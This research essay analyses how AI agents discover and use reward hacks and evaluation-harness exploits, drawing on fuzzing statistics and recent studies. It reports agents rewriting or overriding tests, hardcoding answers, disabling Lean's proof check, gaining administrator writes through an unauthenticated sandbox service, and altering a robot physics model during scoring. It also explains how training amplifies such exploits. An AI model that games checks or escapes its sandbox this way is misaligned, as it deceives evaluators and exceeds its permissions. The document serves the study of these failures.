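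The number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of discoveries because the probabilities $p_i$ vary widely. After $n$ attempts, a fuzzer has found most species with a probability well above $1/n$ and few of those well below it. Doubling the attempts therefore adds mainly the species whose probability lies between $1/(2n)$ and $1/n$. If about 30 species lie in every such interval, each doubling adds about 30. Böhme and Falk simulated this pattern with 1,000 species and got nearly the same curve as in their data. They point out that the law fails if all species are equally likely, because the fuzzer then finds nearly all of them over a fairly short range of attempts.

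If exploits of an evaluation harness vary as widely in probability as the bugs fuzzers find, an auditor needs relatively few runs to check that agents no longer use a known exploit, but more and more runs to find each new kind. The formulas relating discoveries to the number of runs require only that someone can sort the runs into kinds.

### An example with 200 agent runs

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a developer runs an agent 200 times on tasks of the same type and finds 9 kinds of harness exploit, with at most one kind in any run. Four kinds appear once, two appear twice and the other three more often. The estimated discovery probability is

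$$\frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{4}{200} = 2\%,$$

so the developer can expect to wait about 50 runs for the next new kind. The estimated total is

$$9 + \frac{4^2}{2 \times 2} = 13.$$

About four kinds would then remain unseen. If they share the 2% equally, each appears in one run in 200, and the developer would need about 600 more runs for a 95% chance of seeing a particular one.

These estimates are much less certain than those for AFL, which are based on millions of inputs. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a general guarantee for the Good-Turing estimate. Under this guarantee, with 200 runs and 95% confidence, the error could be as large as about 36 percentage points, so we would know only that the discovery probability is below about 38%. The guarantee holds for every possible set of probabilities, and the actual error is usually much smaller.

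Chao1 is very sensitive to small changes when the counts are this low. If one of the kinds seen twice had appeared only once, the estimated total would be 21.5 instead of 13. How the developer classifies exploits matters as much as luck. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies the Good-Turing estimate to text, notes that treating paraphrases as separate kinds inflates $f_1$. Similarly, a developer might decide that two exploits seen once each, such as overwriting `test.py` and deleting its checks, are really one kind. The sample would then contain 8 kinds, two seen once and three seen twice. The discovery probability would fall to 1% and the estimated total to about 8.7, even though the agent's behavior was the same.

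It would therefore be misleading to report that the developer has found 9 of 13 exploits, or 69%. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) recommends that security testers report the number of distinct confirmed findings without presenting it as a fraction of all unknown vulnerabilities.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to 5,001 recorded sessions in which coding agents worked for real users. A language model identified failures of any sort, not just harness exploits, and the researchers grouped them into 538 kinds. They then drew sessions at random to simulate a developer testing an agent. The chance that the next session would show a new kind of failure started at about 15%, and their method needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that it had fallen below 10%, so 200 runs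 are a small sample by this measure.

A developer who checks the estimate after every run and stops as soon as it looks low will sometimes stop because of a lucky streak. To deal with this, Li and colleagues also calculate an upper limit that remains valid however often the developer checks it. The limit ignores how harmful a failure is, so a rare but disastrous kind of failure counts the same as a trivial one.

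### When attempts affect each other

The formulas assume that attempts are independent and that the probabilities stay fixed. AFL already violates the second assumption, because each input that joins its queue changes which inputs it can easily generate next. Ten minutes into the libjpeg-turbo session, Böhme's extrapolation predicted that AFL would execute 71.7% of the program's statements by the 15-minute mark. It actually executed 83.3%, because it had found a way into new code. Still, across six programs and about eight months of fuzzing time, the estimates became more accurate as the number of inputs grew.

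Agents can violate both assumptions more severely. If a laboratory trains the model between runs, the probabilities change, and the earlier counts apply only to the old model. If agents share notes, one discovery can affect every later run. Suppose one of the four exploits seen once in the example had gone into a shared file, and 20 of the runs without an exploit had copied it. Only three kinds would then have appeared once, so the discovery probability would fall to 1.5% and the estimated total to about 11. The sample would look more complete only because some agents copied instead of exploring.

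However, agents can produce similar runs without copying one another. *SWE-Trail* (2026) compared five independent attempts by coding agents at each software issue in a set. The agents often tried to repair the same places in the code, even when all five attempts failed, but they did not simply repeat the same actions. A developer who uses the formulas should therefore make the runs independent by starting each with the same model and a fresh environment, rather than infer independence from the results. Li and colleagues drew their sessions independently and left groups of interacting agents to future work.

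Runs also have to come from the tasks the developer cares about. An estimate from 200 small programming tasks is weak evidence about exploits on long research tasks, where the agent sees different files and scorers. Li and colleagues' method can correct for this mismatch only when the developer knows how much more or less often each task appeared in testing than it will in use.

### Repeated sampling of language models

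Research on language models has found a similar curve. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. They call the share of problems solved "coverage" (also known as pass@k), which is unrelated to a fuzzer's code coverage. On SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one complete agent run per issue and 56% with 250.

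If a model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each attempt, and there are $P$ problems, the expected share solved within $k$ attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{P} \sum_{i=1}^{P} \left[1 - (1 - p_i)^k\right].$$

Apart from the division by $P$, this is the species formula with problems in place of species. However, each problem gets its own $k$ attempts, whereas a fuzzer's input can reveal any species.

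On any one problem, the chance that all $k$ attempts fail is $(1-p_i)^k$, which shrinks exponentially. Across a whole benchmark, the share of unsolved problems often falls much more slowly, roughly as a power of $k$. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain this difference in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* They confirmed the exponential decline on individual mathematics problems and on individual harmful requests that models were pushed to answer. The overall decline is slower because a small number of very hard cases make up a growing share of the unsolved ones as $k$ increases.

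A simple case shows how large the effect is. If every problem has a 50% chance of success per attempt, only 0.1% of problems remain unsolved after 10 attempts. If the chances are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is still 50%, but the unsolved share is

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k \, dp = \frac{1}{k+1},$$

or about 9% after 10 attempts. Halving it again takes roughly twice as many attempts each time. One of the models in the study, Llama 3 8B Instruct, did not follow a power law, and Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this to the absence of very hard cases. Every harmful request succeeded against it within the permitted number of attempts.

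Recent agents also differ in how much they gain from repeated attempts. *CWE-bench* (2026) gave agents four attempts at each of 250 tasks on repairing security weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all four attempts for 138 tasks and on some attempts for another 44, so it solved 182 at least once. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on all four for 132 tasks and on some for another 66, so it solved 198 at least once. The extra attempts helped Claude Opus 5.5 more because its results varied more between attempts.

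Extending such a curve beyond the data is risky. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that $n$ attempts per problem generally cannot determine pass@k for any $k$ greater than $n$, even with an unlimited number of problems. Different mixtures of easy and hard problems can produce the same counts of successes in $n$ attempts but different values of pass@k for larger $k$. Using data released by Brown and colleagues, they calculated the range of failure rates at 1,000 attempts that was compatible with the success counts from 16 attempts per problem. Across four combinations of model and benchmark, the highest rate was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest.

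### Why the shape of the curve does not identify the cause

Broad search should reveal more exploits as the number of runs grows, but the formulas do not support treating a slowly rising curve as a sign of broad search. They include only the probability of success on each task and nothing about how the agent succeeds.

In a hypothetical set of 100 tasks, each task has a flaw in its harness. An agent exploits the flaw in 50% of its runs on 10 of the tasks, 5% on another 30, and 0.5% on the remaining 60, an average of 6.8% across tasks. The table compares the expected number of tasks exploited at least once with the number expected if the probability were 6.8% per run on every task.

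| Runs per task | Exploited tasks, mixed probabilities | Exploited tasks, equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 10 | 25 | 51 |
| 100 | 63 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 |

The mixture produces the slow rise familiar from fuzzing, and would do so even if the agent planned every exploit. Suppose the agent happens to open the scoring script in only some runs, and in those runs it predicts which edit will raise its score and makes that edit. On 10 tasks the script is next to the task description, and the agent opens it half the time. On the others the script is in a subfolder or several levels down, and the agent rarely opens it. The runs differ only in whether the agent found the information it needed to plan the exploit.

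A learned habit can produce the same numbers if some tasks resemble the training tasks more closely and so trigger the habit more often. Broad search can also produce them if random edits hit the flaw more easily in some folders than in others. If all the flaws are equally easy to hit, broad search can instead produce the fast curve in the right-hand column. An agent that exploits some tasks in every run and the rest in none has a completely flat curve, which could reflect either a reliable plan or a rigid habit.

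The shape of a discovery curve can be misleading about whether an agent or a random generator produced it. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared test inputs written by a coding agent with the same number of randomly generated ones, and measured how many faulty programs each set exposed. A single random input had a normalised score of 0.65, compared with 0.32 for a single input from the agent, but further random inputs soon added little. In the later part of the curve, each additional random input exposed another 0.4% of the faulty programs, compared with 2.6% for each additional input from the agent. The agent, which had combined several deliberate testing strategies, therefore produced the curve that rose slowly and kept rising.

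Xie and colleagues also ran the agent without showing it the results of executing its tests, so it could not keep only what worked. The later gain was almost unchanged, at 2.5% per input. The agent's steady progress therefore did not depend on this feedback.

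## How training finds exploits and stores them in a model

Training changes the probabilities that are constants in the discovery formulas. It searches for any behavior that scores well and stores that behavior in the model. Such searches exploited faulty scoring long before language models existed, including some searches that could not plan.

### Scored searches without a plan

In digital evolution, a computer repeatedly copies candidate programs or simulated bodies with random changes and keeps those that do best on an automatic score. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* collects cases in which the winners defeated the purpose of the score. In work published in 1994, Karl Sims evolved creatures made of connected blocks and scored them by their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would walk, but they became tall and rigid and gained speed by falling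 over. When he scored swimming, some creatures twitched small body parts very quickly. The simulator's small errors on fast movements added up to extra energy that drove the creatures through the water at unrealistic speeds.

GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs, came closer to a harness exploit. It scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. Researchers gave it a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another project, the researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because sleeping uses none. The evolved program that deleted the files of correct answers also caused the scorer to give perfect marks to every other program in the population.

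Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of digital organisms from evolving faster replication, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and eliminated any that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates rose anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the organisms evolved to stop replicating when they received them. The organisms had no foresight, although their behavior looks like cunning. The test selected for this behavior by eliminating only the fast organisms that replicated normally during testing.

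Reinforcement learning can produce the same kind of result. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way and did not finish the race, but it scored 20% more on average than human players.

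Evolution keeps an exploit in the genomes of the surviving candidates. Reinforcement learning stores it in the agent by changing the rule that selects the agent's actions, which in a language model is in the weights.

### Reinforcement learning as a search

The training of an agent has a counterpart for each part of a fuzzer's loop.

| | Coverage-guided fuzzer | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
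| Candidate | An input | A rollout |
| Source of variation | Random mutation of stored inputs | Random sampling from the model |
| Feedback | New coverage | Reward from the scorer |
| Where a find is kept | The queue of inputs | The model's weights |
| Value of repeating a find | None | The same reward again |

Fuzzers can also use reinforcement learning. Böttinger and colleagues built one that learns which changes to an input bring a high reward.

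A person can open a fuzzer's queue and read or delete any input in it. A model's weights combine small adjustments from all the training rollouts, and nobody can inspect them to see which exploits they contain. A saved input is useful mainly for the program it came from, whereas a change to the weights can alter what the model does on any task.

An exploit first has to occur by chance. Suppose a laboratory samples 1,024 rollouts for one training update, eight for each of 128 tasks, and the exploit has a probability of 0.001 per rollout. The probability that at least one rollout contains it is

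$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1024} \approx 64\%.$$

If an exploit has a probability of 0.00001 per rollout, the chance that it appears at least once in an update is about 1%. Over 100 updates, that chance rises to 64% if training does not change the exploit's probability. A rare exploit may therefore not appear for most of a training run, and two runs with the same setup can differ because it appeared early in one and late in the other.

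The model must then learn from the rollout that contains the exploit. A common method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), compares rollouts on the same task. Suppose that seven of eight rollouts on the `median` task fail and earn 0, while the eighth rewrites `test.py` and earns 1. The average reward is 1/8. In a variant called Dr. GRPO, the advantage of a rollout, which determines how strongly training reinforces it, is its reward minus this average:

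$$1 - \tfrac{1}{8} = 0.875 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0 - \tfrac{1}{8} = -0.125.$$

Training makes the model's actions in the eighth rollout more likely and its actions in the others slightly less likely. Because the reward doesn't indicate which action earned it, training also reinforces whatever else the model did in that rollout, such as opening the files in a certain order.

The original GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives this as

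$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G},$$

where $k$ of the $G$ rollouts succeed. With one success in eight, $\sigma$ is about 0.33 and the advantages grow to 2.65 and −0.38. In an evenly split group, each success would get only 1. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, treats the difference as a bias towards tasks that the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails. The effect grows with the size of the group. According to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), leaving out the division shrinks the advantage nearly threefold in a group of eight and up to tenfold in groups of 64 to 128. The original formula thus gives a lone discovery an especially strong push.

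How strongly training reinforces an exploit also depends on how often the model solves the task honestly, and the effect is strongest on tasks that the model otherwise fails. If four of the other seven rollouts had contained a correct `median`, the average reward would be 5/8, and the exploit would get an advantage of 0.375, the same as each correct solution. If all seven had been correct, every advantage would be zero and training would not reinforce the exploit.

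### What determines when an exploit takes over

The simplest way to study how quickly training finds an exploit is to plant one whose starting frequency is known. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from Prime Intellect, a company that provides AI training, describes such experiments. A small language model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and the reward included an undisclosed bonus for one word. "Forgotten" appeared in 7.8% of stories before training and in half of them after 11 training steps. "Midnight" started at 1.6% and took 18 steps to reach half, while "copper" started at 0.31% and took 45. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and had reached 47.7% when training stopped at step 100.

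Prime Intellect concludes that training can amplify any exploit, however rare, if the model has some chance of producing it. The experiments support this only for exploits that occur at a rate of at least 0.16%, or about one story in 640. An exploit that occurs once in 100,000 rollouts is 160 times rarer, and many training runs would end before it had appeared often enough to be amplified.

Further experiments varied the difficulty of the visible task, which was to write a short text that met a list of formal requirements. A hidden bonus rewarded the word "silver". When the model got credit only for meeting every requirement, which it almost never did, "silver" appeared in half of the texts after 38 steps. This took 77 steps when seven requirements each earned partial credit and the model could improve gradually. An easy requirement that the model always met delayed it only slightly, to 47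 steps. These results fit the way advantages are calculated. A reward that hardly varies within a group contributes little to the advantages, whether the model always earns it or never does, so the advantages then depend mostly on the bonus.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied flaws in how code is scored. In their main set-up, the model reads in the prompt that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate its solution, but it does not see that function. If the model writes its own `run_tests()`, the harness runs that version, which can pass any code. The researchers trained two of Alibaba's small Qwen models on 992 exercises from the programming site LeetCode. Counting runs with a second flaw, which let the model hardcode examples from the prompt, they recorded 325 training runs with over 19 million rollouts. They define the onset of hacking as the first step at which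 at least half of the rollouts are hacks.

A higher rate of hacking before training did not always lead to an earlier onset. The same starting model also reached onset at very different times when the researchers changed the order of the tasks, the learning rate or the number of rollouts per task. Even runs with identical settings differed considerably. When Deng and colleagues used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of five others with the same settings, the error averaged 24%.

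An exploit's initial rate matters when everything else is equal, but other factors can easily outweigh it. In the forest stories, where more frequent words generally took over sooner, Prime Intellect changed only the word and kept the model, task and training settings the same. Deng and colleagues compared different starting models and settings, which is why their result seems to conflict with the forest stories.

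The onset came earlier with more rollouts per task, as the discovery formula would suggest. But Deng and colleagues measure onset in training steps, and a step with 64 rollouts per task contains four times as many attempts as one with 16, so an earlier onset may have taken just as many rollouts. Giving the model easy tasks first also tended to bring an earlier onset. The researchers tentatively suggest that this order groups the hard tasks late in training, where correct solutions are rare, so few of them compete with the exploit.

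Deng and colleagues used some of these runs to build a simulator that predicts the onset before training starts. For each task, it stores the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack and any other outcome. It samples imaginary rollouts, then adjusts the probabilities using rules learned from real runs. Under these rules, a rewarded hack on one task can make hacks more likely on others. After fitting the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, the researchers predicted the median onset for the larger model under eight training set-ups, with an average error of 11%. They also used it to choose task orders that delayed the onset in real training by 97% on average. Like the discovery formulas, the simulator leaves out how the model arrives at a hack. Its accuracy therefore suggests that the timing, too, is poor evidence for or against planning.

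An exploit can be hard to find but easy to use once found, or the reverse. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) measures discoverability by when hacking begins and exploitability by how fast it spreads after that. In the experiments, a language model scored answers against a list of criteria, and the researchers added a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as certain words or praise of the answer itself. Six of the eight combinations of feature and task set led to hacking, starting between step 68 and step 478.

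The researchers explain the differences with an odds ratio calculated from the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. It compares the odds of the feature in successful answers with the odds in unsuccessful ones. A value of 1 means no association, and a lower value means the feature was less common in successful answers.

| Task set | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
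| Health questions | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health questions | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Following instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Following instructions | A certain format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each task set, hacking began earlier when the odds ratio was higher. A plausible explanation is that a feature common in good answers is reinforced along with them, even before the model produces it often enough for the bonus to matter much. However, this pattern rests on only six cases. The researchers suspect that in the two combinations without hacking, the feature was so rare that the model would have needed many more steps to find it.

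The format bonus was the least exploitable. Once hacking had begun, the other features spread to at least another 40% of answers within 100 steps, but the format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, regardless of the size of the bonus. By then the model had found the exploit but was not yet good at carrying it out. When Wang, Hao and colleagues asked the untrained model to produce each feature, it managed the format in 66% of attempts and the others in at least 95%.

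These flaws were a judge's preferences, which a model can satisfy by adding a few words. Exploiting an evaluation harness may take several correct actions in a row. The distinction also applies to harnesses, but the step counts probably do not. An agent might take a long time to try writing a one-line `test.py`, even if it can do so easily. Another might often try to forge a complicated results file but rarely succeed.

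### Reinforcement learning compared with other searches

None of these experiments shows whether reinforcement learning finds exploits better than sampling the original model many times. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) compared reinforcement learning with three alternatives that had the same number of attempts. Their benchmark, SocioHack, consists of 72 simulated systems of rules. For 32 historical ones, they took real regulations, such as airline ticket conditions and drug patent law, and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. Another 20 are synthetic, with loopholes planted in invented institutions, and the last 20 are fictional versions of these, set in places such as a magical academy.

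The model reads the rules and scoring criteria and writes a plan to score as highly as possible, without being told to look for loopholes. A second language model translates the plan into actions, works out their consequences from fixed rules and calculates the score. When a plan succeeds through a loophole, the system writes a new rule forbidding the loophole, called a patch, and adds the patch to the next prompt. A plan that violates a patch gets no reward. Any other valid plan gets a larger reward if it beats the best score so far or ranks high among the plans sampled with it.

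Each method had 60 attempts per environment. Best-of-N sampled all 60 at once from the unchanged model, without patches. Iterative prompting also used the unchanged model, but showed it the growing list of patches. In the evolutionary search, a language model combined and altered high-scoring plans. Reinforcement learning ran ten rounds of six attempts and updated the weights after each round. Recall is the share of the removed or planted loopholes that at least one plan exploited.

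| Method | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Iterative prompting | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

On the historical rules, reinforcement learning found the most loopholes. It was also the most precise, with 91% of its strategies matching a known loophole, compared with 79% to 84% for the other methods. The comparison with iterative prompting is the most informative, because both methods used the patches but only reinforcement learning changed the model's weights. Reinforcement learning's share of loopholes found was 18 percentage points higher. The prompted model kept writing plans close to its first ones, while training moved the model towards plans it had rarely written before.

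This result did not hold on the other sets. On the fictional rules, the lead over iterative prompting shrank to about one point, and best-of-N, which had no feedback, did best. On the synthetic rules, evolutionary search was slightly ahead. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the structure of the tasks. They argue that real regulations contain many interacting loopholes, so a search that keeps exploring continues to find more, while the planted loopholes are concentrated in one place and every method soon finds what it can.

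The model may also have read about the historical loopholes before this training began, since they are public record. If so, reinforcement learning partly made it more likely to recall them. But Liu and colleagues also trained a model only on the historical rules and tested it on the other two sets, where it did better than models trained on those sets directly. This suggests that recall is not the whole explanation. The best version saved during training led by more than 15 points, though picking the best version overstates the typical lead.

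The researchers also tried to suppress the discoveries, partly by lowering the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. In three of the historical environments, recall was 0.57 at a temperature of 0.3, 0.70 at the normal 1.0 and 0.80 at 1.5. This pattern would be expected if the search depends on varied candidates, because less variation leaves less to select from. But the difference between 0.57 and 0.70 is only about four loopholes in 30, so it may be partly due to chance. In all 32 historical environments, making the penalties in the scoring criteria up to 20 times larger delayed the first successful loophole but had little effect on how many the model eventually found.

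Training kept finding loopholes after earlier ones were patched. Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 to 100 rounds in five of the historical environments. In most of them, the highest score came early, but the number of distinct loopholes kept growing, to 65 for airline tickets and 64 for drug patents. Many of the patches banned particular wording but did not block the underlying mechanism. Later plans often used the same mechanism in wording that complied with the patch, usually for a lower score.

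It is unclear how much of this applies to evaluation harnesses. In SocioHack, the model writes a single plan without using tools, and language models simulate the consequences and decide which loopholes match. A harness runs real code and can enforce a repair mechanically. If `test.py` is locked, an agent cannot get past the lock by describing its edit differently. Many harnesses also have only a few flaws, each with a large reward, which makes them more like the synthetic and fictional rules than the historical ones. SocioHack is therefore good evidence that training can find exploits the original model tends not to produce, but weak evidence that training finds harness flaws more efficiently than repeated sampling does.

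### How an exploit becomes a habit

A fuzzer's user can supply seeds that already get past a difficult check. The examples used to fine-tune a model before reinforcement learning can have a similar effect, even by accident. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model receives the problem in `solution.py` and the checking code in `test.py`, and can rewrite both. The reward depends on whether `test.py` passes, while the researchers separately check whether the model solved the original problem.

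When the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to eight models, only two learned to exploit the harness. They then fine-tuned the other six on solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, which had occasionally cheated when it could not find an answer. They kept every solution that passed the tests, as developers commonly do, so the training data included the cheating solutions, which made up about 1.2% of the 15,599 examples, or fewer than 200.

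After fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated. During the reinforcement learning that followed, most began to cheat within 100 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on 96% of problems. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero throughout. When the researchers removed the cheating examples and repeated the same training with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it did not learn to cheat. The examples had made the exploit easier for reinforcement learning to find, but a developer who measured only the cheating rate before reinforcement learning would have seen no warning. This agrees with the result of Deng and colleagues.

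The two models that the researchers examined closely had each settled on a different method. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrote the check in `test.py` in nearly all its exploits. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had found its exploit through reinforcement learning alone, left `test.py` untouched and changed the target number in `solution.py` to one it could reach. Both models could have used either method, but the first one that succeeded kept earning the full reward, so training put little pressure on the model to switch.

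A model might prefer one method because it has learned a habit, or because it compares its options each time and always finds the same one easiest. Khalifa and colleagues found another sign of a fixed response in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which cheated on 96% of problems when it always chose the most probable next word, but on 85% with normal sampling. Random variation sometimes led the model away from its usual response, and it did not always arrive at an exploit another way.

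The training also increased test exploitation on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share with hardcoded answers rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Because hardcoding is a different technique from rewriting `test.py`, Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit tests. The language model that classified the solutions checked only for hardcoding, so it would have missed any other technique that carried over.

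EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* tests more directly how far such a disposition extends. The group built djinn, a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type has a flawed scorer that accepts it, and a secure scorer shows whether the solution works. The easiest exploit is to insert a certain string as a comment. A harder one is to change the inputs from which the scorer later computes the expected answers. The problem descriptions contain hints, disguised as specifications or error messages, from which a model could in principle work out the flaw.

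EleutherAI first tried reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models, but they learned to exploit the scorers very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. The researchers therefore fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B both found around 35% of the new ones. Without this request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of cases, while Qwen's rate fell below 5%.

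The two models were thus about equally able to find a new exploit, and a test of ability alone would have rated them as equally risky. But they differed greatly in how readily they looked for one. EleutherAI suspects this difference also explains why Qwen models learned to hack so slowly in reinforcement learning. If a model rarely tries exploits, training has few chances to reward them, even if the model could find them when asked.

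The GPT-OSS result is hard to explain as a learned habit alone, because the model also succeeded on types of exploit that were missing from its training. It seems to have acquired a general tendency to exploit scorers, but it still had to find the particular flaw in each new problem. It may already have been able to do that, because fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could find beforehand when asked. Training can therefore store something as narrow as one edit to one file or as broad as a tendency to look for flaws, and in the second case the model still has to do some search or planning in each run.

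### When a stored exploit looks like a plan

When a trained agent rewrites `test.py` on its first try, the search that led to the edit may have happened during training, and it may have been very large. Training runs in Deng and colleagues' experiments averaged about 59,000 rollouts. After such a run, a model can carry out on its first try an exploit that began as one lucky attempt among thousands, just as Ofria's organisms could respond to his test without understanding its purpose.

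Researchers need the training rollouts to count those earlier attempts. They could also use them to see whether the exploit began as a rare accident and how quickly it spread. Developers may have these rollouts, but outside evaluators usually receive only the finished model.

A model may plan its exploits even if training first found them by search. In some rewarded rollouts, the model may have read the scorer, predicted what an edit would do and then made the edit. Training would have reinforced this planning as well as the edit, and the model could then plan exploits for a harness it had never seen. A model that immediately edits `test.py` could be repeating a reinforced edit or acting on a prediction of what the edit will do. Distinguishing the two requires an experiment that changes what the edit achieves.

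## How an agent finds and uses a harness flaw within one run

The log of a single run records which files the agent opened, what it tried, and what it did after a failure. This is some evidence of whether the agent repeated an edit it learned in training or predicted what the edit would do, but it is not enough to tell for certain.

### From honest work to submission

*BenchShield* describes a run from Terminal-Bench 3, a set of difficult command-line tasks for agents. The agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks every proof. It submitted its work as a patch, a file listing changes to the source code. The harness applied the patch and rebuilt the project from scratch in a separate environment.

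The agent tried two ways around the proof. One was to edit the build cache, which stores earlier compilation results. This edit never became part of the patch, so it could not affect the score, and the agent abandoned this approach. The other was to edit the proof's source file. The agent turned on a debugging option that makes Lean skip the kernel's check, then submitted an expression of the wrong type as its proof. The patch contained both changes, so the harness rebuilt the project with the check off and gave the run full marks.

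Most steps an agent takes to find and use a harness flaw have a rough counterpart in fuzzing, though the agent may skip some steps or return to earlier ones.

| Step | What the agent does | Nearest counterpart in a fuzzer |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | Works on the task as intended | Running the seeds |
| Obstacle | Fails a test or runs short of time | Coverage stops growing at a difficult check |
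| Inspection | Reads the folder, the settings or the scorer | A white-box fuzzer's analysis of the code |
| Probe | Tries a small action to learn whether a route is open | Running one mutated input |
| Exploit | Makes the change that should earn a pass | An input that triggers a bug |
| Submission | Hands in the work for scoring | Saving the input for a person to examine |

A fuzzer gets a verdict after every input, but an agent often gets the official verdict only after submission, and until then it must rely on feedback from its own folder. An edited cache might make the project build in that folder but have no effect when the harness rebuilds it. The agent may have dropped the cache because it predicted this, or because the edit brought no visible progress, which is closer to how a fuzzer discards an input.

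Another run contains a clearer sequence of probes. The agent had to plan city districts in the game Civilization VI, without administrator rights. It tried to open the folder with the reference solution and was denied access. It also could not write to the output folder, where its answer belonged. It then explored its environment and found that the service controlling the sandbox, the isolated system it was working in, accepted commands without a password. The agent requested the service's version number, uploaded a throwaway file through the service, and then uploaded its answer to the output folder with administrator rights. The harness later rejected the file, and the run scored zero.

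Each later probe tested something the next step needed, and random mutation would rarely produce those probes in that order. The sequence looks like a strategy, although the agent's prediction about the final step was wrong.

An agent can also debug an exploit. In a third run, the agent had to write a program that generates movements for a two-legged robot. It included a function that rewrote the harness's model of the robot during scoring, making the robot's parts almost weightless so that nearly any movement would pass the physics check. In one revision, the agent corrected how this function looked up the model file so that it would find the file during scoring. A fuzzer also improves a promising input in steps, but it keeps whichever random change works, whereas the agent made a specific correction for scoring that would happen only after it had finished.

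### What the trajectory corpus contains

These runs belong to a collection of 456 that three annotators reviewed independently. *BenchShield* drew the collection from more than 31,000 public runs: 23,648 from the benchmark SkillsBench, 7,834 from ClawsBench, and the checks that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 3 had run on their own tasks. Each run had to have a complete record, including the task files, the agent's actions and the scorer's output.

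The annotators found reward hacking in 314 of the 456 runs, or 69%. They divided these runs into 419 episodes, each a separate route to a higher score, and 80 runs contained more than one.

The 69% is not an estimate of how often agents cheat, because the 456 runs are not a random sample of the 31,000. Terminal-Bench 3 alone supplied 383 of the 456. The collection also mixes exploits that occurred naturally with ones that someone deliberately elicited. An elicited exploit can show how a flaw works, but it is weak evidence of how often agents would use the flaw unprompted. Dividing by the original number of runs doesn't give the rate either. The 48 runs with reward hacking from SkillsBench are 0.2% of its 23,648 runs, but the collection doesn't show how many of the others contained exploits.

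The collection is more useful for showing the order of events. The median first attempt at an exploit came 60% of the way through a run, and the median first success came at 76%. Agents usually started exploring early and did legitimate work before they attempted an exploit. Failed episodes count towards the first median but not the second, so the gap between them doesn't measure how long an agent typically needs to make an exploit work.

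An agent that first tries an exploit late in a run may have done so because honest work stalled. It may also have needed that long to find a flaw, or a failing test may have triggered a habit. Such a habit is plausible because training tends to reinforce exploits most strongly on tasks that the model otherwise fails.

In 110 of the 419 episodes, the exploit was a chain that began with one flaw and ended with another. Most of these chains (69) began with access to hidden information, and only four ended with it. Flaws in how the harness collects the score or handles errors came last in 77 chains and first in five. In the most common combination, the agent gained control of a file that the harness trusted, and the harness then read the score from a source that the agent could write to.

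Blind search rarely completes a chain of steps without feedback that the first step worked, such as the feedback that lets a fuzzer pass a four-byte check one byte at a time. Agents often get such feedback, since a command line shows whether a file could be written. A completed chain is therefore strong evidence against blind search only when the intermediate steps gave no feedback.

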